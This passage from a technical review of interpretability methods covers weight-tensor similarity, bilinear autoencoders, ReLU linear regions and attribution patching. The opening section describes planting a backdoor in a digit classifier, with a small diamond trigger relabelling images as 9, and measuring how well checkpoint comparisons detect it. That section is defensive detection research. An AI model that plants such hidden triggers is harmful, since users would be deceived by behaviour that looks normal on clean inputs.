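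They tested it on a backdoor. During training on house numbers, they began to relabel every image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The network learned the trick with 96% success and still scored 81% on clean test images. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity across it:

| Measure | Gap at the backdoor |
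|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure needs the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have. Tensor similarity identified the right digit without any images, but it needs a checkpoint from before the attack, and it reveals a change without revealing the diamond. Gaussian noise is also an odd basis for comparison, because two models may differ a lot on noise and hardly at all on the inputs people give them. A low similarity is therefore only a reason to look closer.

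Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the measure to 101 checkpoints of a two-layer bilinear attention model trained on text, where it separated stages of training that the other measures did not clearly distinguish. They acknowledge that they have done more to show how to detect changes than how to trace them to components.

### Autoencoders with quadratic latents

Bilinear layers can also help interpret ordinary models. A standard SAE needs many one-directional latents to cover a curved feature. In a *bilinear autoencoder*, each latent is a quadratic form $x^\top Q x$, and the network reconstructs the matrix of products $xx^\top$ instead of $x$. A latent with two equal eigenvalues, $(v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2$, is constant on a circle centered at the origin in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. If the weekdays lie on such a circle, this one latent fires on all of them, and the position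 of $x$ on the circle identifies the day.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained bilinear autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, grouped latents that interact, and plotted the activations in the three main dimensions of each group. About half of the roughly 50 groups they inspected had visible nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, built the grouping into training and compared three kinds of latent on Qwen 3.5 (0.8B): single squares $(w \cdot x)^2$, sparse mixtures of squares, and unrestricted quadratic forms. Unrestricted forms had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by mixtures and then single squares. Five dimensions captured most of the mixtures well, whereas the unrestricted forms spread over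 nearly all dimensions.

The ordering of the errors is weak evidence for curved features, since each kind of latent is more flexible than the one before. The plots are more persuasive, but nobody has yet edited these latents and checked that the model's behaviour changes accordingly, which Dooms and colleagues name as the next step. Another limitation is that the latent $(w \cdot x)^2$ has the same value for $w$ and $-w$, so it can't separate the two features of an antipodal pair, the most persistent arrangement in the toy models of superposition.

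Across autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual latents matched only 15 to 50%, while the reconstruction maps agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This resembles the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found beneath unstable SAE latents. Part of this pattern follows mathematically, because with no sparsity penalty and unrestricted forms, the best solution is principal component analysis applied to $xx^\top$, which fixes the subspace but not the axes within it.

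### The retraining objection

Apart from those for these autoencoders, the exact results in this section apply to models that hardly anyone deploys. Most current open language models use softmax attention and a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which computes $\text{swish}(Lx) \odot (Rx)$. The swish function multiplies its input $t$ by $\text{sigmoid}(\beta t)$, and this sigmoid factor prevents the MLP from being written exactly as a tensor.

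One reply is that developers could train bilinear models, because they perform almost as well. At equal data, Pearce and colleagues found a loss of 1.337 for a small bilinear transformer and 1.321 for a SwiGLU one, a gap that about 6% more data would close. At equal training time, the gap vanished. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models with 500 million parameters and also replaced the softmax. These models needed about 4% more data, and Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. These results are better than I would have guessed. But they come from models far smaller than the ones people worry about, and a company would have to accept any drop in performance, even a small one, in exchange for interpretability benefits that remain mostly unproven.

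Another reply is to convert an existing model by gradually lowering $\beta$ to 0 as training continues. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid in SwiGLU is constant at one half, so the layer becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, using little compute (400 million tokens of text on a single graphics card). The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained equally long without the change, and the gap was still closing. However, the converted model still has softmax attention, and it is a different model from the one in use, so a hidden flaw in the original could disappear or change during conversion.

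The last option is to leave the model alone and approximate it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the polynomial closest to a given MLP or gated layer, and their quadratic versions explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs. This is the most practical reply, since it needs no retraining. A single neuron shows where it might fail. Let $t$ be a standard Gaussian input. The best quadratic for $\text{ReLU}(t)$ is roughly $0.2 + 0.5t + 0.2t^2$, and the fit gets worse as the neuron fires less often:

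| Neuron | Share of inputs on which it fires | Variance explained by the best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(t)$ | 50% | 97% |
| $\text{ReLU}(t - 1)$ | 16% | 80% |
| $\text{ReLU}(t - 2)$ | 2% | 35% |

Rarely active neurons contribute little to the total variance, so an approximation can explain 95% of a layer's variance and still be badly wrong about them. A quadratic also has no threshold, so it can't zero out interference as a ReLU with a negative bias does.

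Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that bilinear models would be a useful test bed even if nobody adopted them. I agree, but the squaring network that Scherlis and colleagues solved is a bilinear layer with $L = R$, and it didn't form the polytopes that the ReLU network did. If bilinear language models also arrange their features differently, a method that works perfectly on them may have been tested on an easier problem than the one in deployed models.

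## Linear regions of ReLU networks

Bilinear layers make a network easier to analyse by removing the ReLU. The alternative is to keep the ReLU and use the fact that it is linear except at zero. When the set of neurons that are on (those with positive output) is fixed, the network is a chain of matrices. The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region of input space called a *linear region* or polytope. If one studies only the later layers, the regions are in activation space instead. These polytopes are different from the triangles and pentagons of the toy models, whose corners are feature directions.

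### One affine map per region

Take a network with two inputs, three neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \quad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad a_3 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \quad y = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - \tfrac12).$$

Each first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a straight line, and the three lines form a triangle. In $d$ dimensions, the line becomes a *hyperplane*, a flat surface of dimension $d-1$. Three neurons have eight possible on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this example. The neurons can't all be off, because that would require two inputs that are not positive but add up to at least 1.

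For any two-layer network, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Inside one region these matrices are constant, and

$$y = S_2 W_2 S_1 W_1\, x + S_2\,(W_2 S_1 b_1 + b_2).$$

This is an *affine* map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Four of the regions in the example are:

| Region | First-layer neurons on | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
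| Inside the triangle, $x_1 + x_2 > \tfrac12$ | all three | $x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12$ |
| $x_1 > \tfrac12$, $x_2 < 0$, $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | first and third | $x_1 - \tfrac12$ |
| $x_2 < 0$, $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | first | $x_1 - \tfrac12$ |
| $x_1 < 0$, $x_2 < 0$ | third | $0$ |

The second and third rows have different on/off patterns but the same map, because the third neuron has no weight in the second layer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes activation regions, whose inputs share a pattern, from linear regions, which merge neighbouring activation regions that share a map. People often conflate the two. An activation region is always convex, since each neuron contributes one linear inequality, but merging can produce a linear region that isn't. With generic weights, most neighbouring activation regions have different maps, so the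 two counts are nearly equal.

The matrix in the affine map is the network's Jacobian at $x$, so a gradient computed at $x$ may not describe how the output changes once the input crosses a region boundary.

### How many regions there can be

For $m$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions, Zaslavsky's formula gives the largest possible number of regions:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(d,m)} \binom{m}{i} .$$

Three lines divide a plane into at most $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$ regions. Ten lines give at most 56, so ten neurons with two inputs can produce at most 56 of their 1,024 possible patterns. All $2^m$ patterns can occur only if there are at least as many dimensions as neurons. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that hyperplanes in general position reach the maximum, so the formula usually gives the actual count for a single layer. For a layer the shape of GPT-2 small's MLPs, with 3,072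 neurons and 768 input dimensions, it gives more than $10^{748}$ regions.

A second layer also cuts the space, but its boundaries bend. In the example, the second-layer neuron switches where $a_1 + a_2 = \tfrac12$. From the left, this boundary runs along $x_2 = \tfrac12$, turns diagonal at $(0, \tfrac12)$, then turns again at $(\tfrac12, 0)$ and runs straight down. It can bend only where it meets a first-layer line, because the map that feeds the neuron changes only there. The boundary cuts three of the seven regions in two, so the network has ten regions.

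Depth can multiply regions much faster than this. Two neurons can compute the tent-shaped function

$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x) - \text{ReLU}(4x - 2),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. The layer in effect folds the interval in the middle, so any cut the next layer makes appears in both halves. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can cut a line into only 21. The survey describes a general version by Montúfar and colleagues, in which $L$ layers of $m$ neurons produce $m^L$ pieces.

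### How many there are in ordinary networks

The tent construction is fragile. If the first layer's peak reached only 0.4, the second layer's fold at 0.5 would never happen, and the two layers together would produce two pieces instead of four. Hanin and Rolnick argue that ordinary networks lack the coordination it needs. A neuron creates many boundaries only if its input swings back and forth across its threshold many times, which takes either very large gradients or a threshold placed exactly within a small range of oscillation. They prove that, for random weights and biases with well-behaved gradients, the average number of regions per unit volume is at most

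$$\frac{(T m)^d}{d!},$$

where $m$ is now the total number of neurons in all layers, $d$ is the input dimension, and $T$ is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, and the bound applies when there are at least as many neurons as input dimensions.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that $T$ stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions as networks trained. For networks with three layers of 32 neurons, the prediction is about 96 regions along a line and $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ in a plane. Networks trained on handwritten digits stayed close to 96 regions along a line, even when the labels were scrambled. Networks that had to memorise random points in the plane, a task where more regions would help, ended with only a small multiple of 4,608.

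The regions are "surprisingly few" only relative to a very large maximum. The digit images have 784 dimensions, more than the 96 neurons, so the theorem's bound is $2^{96}$ per unit volume, which is too large to rule anything out. The counts in the experiments are small because regions were counted only on lines and planes.

### Simple shapes

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted the faces of linear regions in ordinary networks and found relatively few, both at initialisation and after training. A region can have a face for nearly every neuron, and they construct networks where this happens by making the first layer form a many-sided cone and having every later neuron cut only that cone. Their explanation for the low counts in ordinary networks is that a region becomes more complicated only if several later boundaries cross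 inside it, which rarely happens because most regions are small.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights the regions have at most $2d$ faces on average, the same number as a $d$-dimensional cube, whatever the width and depth. The proof adds neurons one at a time and counts the regions and the walls between them. Suppose a new boundary consists of $p$ flat pieces that meet along $q$ creases. Each piece splits one region in two, so the boundary adds $p$ regions. The pieces are themselves $p$ new walls, and the boundary also splits $q$ old walls in two, so it adds $p + q$ walls in total. The new boundary is itself a space of dimension $d-1$ divided into pieces, so by induction $q \le (d-1)p$, and the number of new walls is at most $dp$. There are therefore never more than $d$ walls per region, and since each wall is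 a face of two regions, the average number of faces is at most $2d$. In the example, the bent boundary has three pieces and two creases. It raises the number of regions from 7 to 10 and the number of walls from 9 to 14, which makes an average of 2.8 faces per region.

In their experiments on trained networks, the average number of neighbours per region quickly approached $2d$ as the networks grew, and regions that contained data had more neighbours than empty ones. So regions are simple compared with what a network could in principle produce. But at $d = 4096$, if the average were near the bound, describing a region would still take about 8,000 inequalities on average.

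### The polytope lens

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed linear regions, rather than neurons or directions, as the units of interpretation. Its main objection to directions is that making an activation vector longer can change the network's answer. If a feature is a direction, this should change only the feature's strength. In one experiment, scaling up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar changed an image classifier's answer to "cheetah". A longer vector switches different neurons on and off later in the network, so it goes through a different chain of matrices.

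Regions whose activation patterns differ in only one neuron usually have similar affine maps. A network can therefore process two inputs similarly by mapping them to nearby regions. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby regions, and the number of neurons on which two inputs' activation patterns differ (the Hamming distance) measures how differently the network processes them. Black and colleagues derived three predictions from this view and tested them on the image classifier InceptionV1. They also tested the first prediction on GPT-2.

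**Each region should have a single meaning.** Researchers clustered the on/off patterns of GPT-2 small's neurons on a sample of text, ignoring how strongly each neuron fired. Tokens with similar meanings still ended up together. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with thousands of random neurons, clustering the patterns would be much the same as clustering the activations by direction. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the Hamming distance between two patterns would closely track the angle between the two activations. The same study also found that most of the directions it extracted by matrix factorisation from layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a single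 meaning, even though each direction passes through many regions.

**Boundaries should separate meanings.** Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between two images by dividing the Hamming distance between their patterns by the ordinary distance between their activations. The density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew towards the output, and didn't appear in an untrained network. This is the best evidence for the proposal, because the untrained control shows that the extra boundaries come from training.

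Black and colleagues predicted that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the classifier's answer mainly where the vector crossed many region boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and the origin, even for random directions. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the answer kept changing. They consider the prediction partially supported because the shell may mark the smallest scale at which a direction keeps its meaning.

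A ReLU network's predicted class can change without any neuron switching on or off, because the map on each linear region includes a constant term. For example, if two classes have scores $t + 2$ and $2t$ when an activation is scaled by $t$, the second class overtakes the first at $t = 2$ inside a single region. So a direction may not keep the same meaning throughout a linear region, even in a pure ReLU network.

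### Too many regions, and no way to combine them

The number of regions is also a practical problem. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, call listing all of them wildly impractical and point out that many contain no data, either because they lie outside the range of real inputs or because they are too small. Looking only at visited regions doesn't help much, because a region that appears once or twice in a large dataset can't help explain other inputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recorded the activation patterns of a small two-layer transformer on 220,738 samples. The first MLP layer had 67,313 distinct patterns, or about three samples per pattern, and the second had 145,834, or about 1.5.

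So one has to group regions, and the network provides no rule for doing so. Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the affine maps and kept much of the networks' accuracy, which suggests that many distinctions between regions are redundant. But any clustering puts each input in exactly one group. Happy texts about cats, sad texts about cats and happy texts about dogs would be three unrelated clusters, and the description wouldn't show that the first two share a subject. Directions can represent what these texts share, because one can add a direction for mood to a direction for subject. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't yet break a network down into features that can be understood independently, and suggest looking for an overcomplete set of directions among the patterns themselves.

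Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may offer a compromise between compactness and accuracy. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) observe in *SplInterp* that an SAE is itself a piecewise affine function, with one region for each set of active latents. The regions share their directions, so a few thousand latents can describe an enormous number of regions. However, an SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than a piecewise affine autoencoder that could choose separate directions for every region.

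In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) give each region its own directions. They fit up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with a centre and ten local directions, to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE latents in most settings. Because the regions are based on where the activations lie rather than where neurons switch on or off, the results support local descriptions in general but not the polytope lens in particular. The regions also still have to be grouped, since a broad concept such as emotion covers many neighbouring ones.

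### Smooth activations and attention

Strictly speaking, most current language models have no linear regions at all, because of their smooth activation functions, normalisation and softmax attention.

Smooth activations are the easiest of these to accommodate. In the theory of *splines*, functions made of simple pieces, each neuron in a ReLU layer applies either an "off" map or an "on" map. Black and colleagues describe an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk that instead gives each neuron a probability of being on. The swish function fits this exactly, since $t \cdot \text{sigmoid}(t)$ is the average of 0 and $t$ with weight $\text{sigmoid}(t)$ on $t$. At $t = 2$ the neuron is 88% on and outputs 1.76. However, every input now has its own mixture of maps, so the boundaries between regions blur and one can no longer count the regions exactly.

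For attention, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) uses *tropical geometry*, in which taking a maximum replaces addition. As the attention scores are multiplied by a growing factor, softmax approaches a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring token, and in that limit attention divides the space into polytopes. The regions can then be counted, but only in this limiting case. A real head often spreads its attention over many tokens, and then there are no sharp boundaries between regions.

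Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, agree that counting regions doesn't by itself explain anything, and start from the one place where a transformer has exact regions with names. The last matrix gives token $j$ the score $u_j \cdot h + b_j$, where $u_j$ is the token's output vector and $h$ is the final activation. The activations for which token $j$ has the top score form a convex region. It is also a cell of a *power diagram*, which assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance minus a weight:

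$$\Big\|h - \frac{u_j}{2}\Big\|^2 - \Big(b_j + \frac{\|u_j\|^2}{4}\Big) = \|h\|^2 - (u_j \cdot h + b_j).$$

The left side is smallest exactly when the token's score is largest. There are only as many cells as tokens in the vocabulary, which keeps their number manageable. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one of these cells, or a union of several, and trace the cells back through earlier layers. In one test, their method recovered the correct factual token from a model whose prompt contained interfering text. But a cell identifies the next token, which isn't the same as the subject of the text. For example, a long passage about dogs whose next word is "the" lies in the cell for "the".

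### Stable regions in language models

One can also define regions by what the model does, without looking at individual neurons. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer in 50 steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and plotted how far the final activation moved. For unrelated prompts, the curve was typically flat, then jumped, then went flat again, as though the activation had left one stable region and entered another. In randomly initialised models, the curve was close to a straight line. In two model families with up to 7 billion parameters, the jumps became sharper over training and with model size. Other families behaved similarly, except Gemma.

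Along a path with a single visible jump in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone. (A gate roughly decides whether a neuron in a modern MLP is on.) Most boundaries of the kind Black and colleagues studied therefore barely affect the output, while in a few places the output changes a lot. This is a serious problem for treating individual polytopes as units, but it fits the idea that groups of them matter. It also suggests the missing rule for grouping them, namely that two regions belong together if the model's output barely changes between them. The steps that Gupta and colleagues found between weekdays look like the same effect within a single concept.

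The link between stable regions and meaning is less certain. For pairs of similar prompts the curves were nearly straight, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within one stable region. But they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows that the change was even and doesn't show whether it was small. The curves for similar and dissimilar prompts were also less distinct from each other in larger Qwen2 models. They did not measure the size of a stable region directly, and their comparison with polytopes is based on the gate counts.

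### Explaining single decisions

The exact regions are more useful for small networks. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses them to answer "why" and "why not" questions about networks that control machines. Researchers usually explain a simpler model trained to imitate the network, but that model may behave differently from the original.

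To explain why the network chose an action, the method records the on/off pattern, writes down the inequalities that define the region, and adds those that make the chosen action score highest. It then removes every inequality that follows from the others, which takes one linear program per inequality. To explain why the network did not choose another action, it checks whether that action scores highest anywhere in the same region. If it doesn't, the method flips one neuron in the pattern, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the action can score highest. The explanation is the list of inequalities that changed.

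Suppose the example network makes a machine brake when $y$ is positive and do nothing otherwise, and the input is $(0.75, -1)$. The "why not do nothing" answer is good. Flipping the second-layer neuron is enough, so the network brakes because $x_1 > \tfrac12$. The "why" answer contains three inequalities:

$$x_1 > \tfrac12, \qquad x_2 < 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 < 1 .$$

The last one is irrelevant to the decision, because it comes from the neuron that has no effect on the output. The network would also brake at $(3, -1)$. The method finds the shortest description of a *region*, which can be longer than the shortest reason for the decision. Similarly, the region reached with the fewest flips may not be the one reached with the smallest change in the input.

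In the worst case the "why not" search has to try all $2^m$ patterns, although Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner in practice. Readability is a more immediate limit, because each inequality usually involves every input variable and the list grows with the number of neurons. Listing a region's corners is clearer in two or three dimensions, but a box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners. Woods and colleagues suggest making the weights sparse so that each inequality involves fewer variables. They have not yet tested the explanations on users.

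## Jacobians and first-order attribution

Inside one linear region, a ReLU network's Jacobian predicts exactly how the output responds to a change in the input. Interpretability experiments usually make changes too large to stay inside one region. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on a clean prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one internal activation with its value from a corrupted prompt such as "City: Beijing, Country:". They then recompute the later layers and measure how much the output changes. This gives the true effect of the replacement, but every component needs its own forward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per token position.

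### Gradient times difference

Taylor's theorem offers a cheaper estimate. Let $a$ be the clean activation, $a + \delta$ its replacement, and $M$ a score computed from the output, such as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". Then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$. If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the way, the remainder is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$.

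*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda introduced, keeps only the first term, so its error is the sum of the remaining terms. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass gives all the gradients, because it starts from the derivatives of $M$ at the last layer and multiplies by the transposed Jacobian of each earlier layer in turn. The method therefore scores every component in the model with three passes.

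The estimate can be badly wrong. Take $M(a) = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and move $a$ from 0 to 2:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $\text{ReLU}(1) - \text{ReLU}(-1)$ | 1 |
| Gradient at 0, times difference | $0 \times 2$ | 0 |
| Gradient at 2, times difference | $1 \times 2$ | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | $\tfrac12 \times 2$ | 1 |

Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts changes the size of the estimate from 0 to 2, although the true effect only changes sign. Adding the second-order term doesn't help, because the function is linear on each side of its kink, so the Hessian is zero at both endpoints.

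### Integrated gradients and completeness

*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line between the two points. In the example, the gradient is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, so the average is $\tfrac12$. In practice, one estimates this average from a few points on the path. Five evenly spaced points give an attribution of 0.8 or 1.2, depending on which end they include.

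With several inputs, the score of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \partial_j f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha ,$$

where $x'$ is the starting point, or *baseline*. As $\alpha$ increases, $f$ changes at the rate $\sum_j (x_j - x'_j)\,\partial_j f$. Integrating this rate gives the whole change in $f$, so the scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called *completeness*.

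Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how to divide it among the inputs. For the product $x_1x_2$, the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives each input a score of $\tfrac12$, and these add up to the correct total of 1. But neither score equals the effect of changing that input alone. Turning on one input from $(0, 0)$ has no effect, and turning one off from $(1, 1)$ lowers the output by 1.

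### What complete scores can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more serious limit on methods that are both complete and *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. Someone who sees only such scores can do no better than random guessing at basic questions about the model's local behavior, such as whether raising $x_j$ slightly would raise the output.

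The reason is visible with one input. Compare

$$f(a) = \text{ReLU}(a - 1), \qquad g(a) = \text{ReLU}(2a) - \text{ReLU}(3a - 3).$$

Both functions are 0 at $a = 0$ and 1 at $a = 2$, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives $a$ a score of 1 in both cases. But at $a = 2$ the first function is rising and the second is falling. With more inputs, we can add such functions together, and linearity then determines each input's score in the same way. The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models rich enough to contain functions like these. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

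The theorem doesn't rule out attribution in general. The ordinary gradient distinguishes $f$ from $g$, since it is 1 for one and $-1$ for the other, and it is reliable for very small changes. Most methods also work on linear models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. Their theorem guarantees failure for the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't prove that integrated gradients fails on a particular trained network. However, they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

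Activation patching runs the model and measures the effect of one specific replacement rather than behaviour across a neighbourhood, so the theorem does not rule out accurate estimates of patching effects. It does undermine the common practice of extrapolating from those effects to other interventions. If a component computes $g$, patching it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but steering it further to 3 brings the output back to 0.

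### Saturation and cancellation

If researchers use attribution patching only to shortlist components and then patch those components directly, overestimates do little harm, because direct patching reveals them. But a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate never makes the shortlist, so the error goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of such misses.

Linear estimates can fail when attention is saturated. When a single key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other keys. If that score falls from 6 to $-6$, the weight drops from 0.998 to 0.002, but the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.03 because the slope at 6 is so small. AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and uses gradients only for what comes after. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

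The linear estimate can also fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.1. To reduce this error, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect removes that part from the estimate, so the remaining effects no longer cancel as closely.

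Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so correcting for it matters less when averaging over many pairs.

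### Scoring connections instead of components

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same formula to *edges*, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. The highest-scoring edges form a candidate circuit. On two of three tasks with known circuits, this approach recovered the circuits better than ACDC, a slower method that actually patches the edges.

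The scores were poor estimates of the true patching effects. On the third task, they explained only 27% of the variance, and the main problem was noise rather than a constant factor, which rescaling could have fixed. Syed and colleagues read the fitted line's slope of 0.53 as a sign that the estimates are about twice too large, but a weak correlation flattens a fitted line by itself. An $R^2$ of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 means that the estimates and the true effects have nearly the same spread.

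Edge attribution also fails when the score is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions, which is a popular choice. This divergence is zero when nothing is patched and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings. EAP-IG uses the same path as integrated gradients but lacks the completeness guarantee, because an internal activation generally doesn't move in a straight line when the inputs do.

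They tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. A circuit is *faithful* if the model still performs the task when all the edges outside the circuit carry corrupted activations. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from plain edge attribution were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. One reason was that plain edge attribution gave a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which the task requires. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. Across the six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain edge attribution. On indirect object identification, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 (where 1 is the full model's performance), while circuits from real patching exceeded 0.8.

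EAP-IG did better mainly at ranking the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a circuit, but surprisingly its errors were not consistently smaller. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the whole family of edge methods, including EAP-IG, needs a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

### Adding the second-order term

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the Taylor expansion. It computes the vector $H\delta$ directly by differentiating the scalar $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, so it never forms the full Hessian $H$. This takes one additional backward pass per component.

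The curvature that matters comes from everything downstream of the patched neuron. In three model families, it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Using only the neuron's own curvature made the estimates far worse, with errors above 750%.

For large replacements, a single second-order step can overshoot. Splitting the move into $K$ smaller steps and correcting each one divides the bound on the remainder by $K^2$. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

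| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The results are impressive for indirect objects, apart from the overshoot on Pythia, but not for factual recall, where the Taylor expansion may not be the main problem. Integrated gradients along a component's own path should become exact as the number of points grows. With ten points, it still left an error of 40.6% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the 40.7% from five corrected steps. Either the score changes very abruptly along these paths or part of the measured error has another source.

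A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate can also indicate that the estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its second-order term was 1.32 times its estimate, far above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, this cutoff flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Correcting only the flagged components saves much of the computation needed to correct them all.

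### Learning from a few exact measurements

The errors also follow patterns, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses these patterns to correct the estimates without second derivatives. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and components tended to be wrong in the same direction on new prompts as on old ones.

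On a single prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Rank the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group for real.
2. Take the median error of this sample and add it to the estimate of every component not measured.
3. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 real patches per MLP layer, this lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26% compared with using the same running time for step 3 alone. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement comes from better estimates of the many smaller effects. The sample has to represent ordinary components. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

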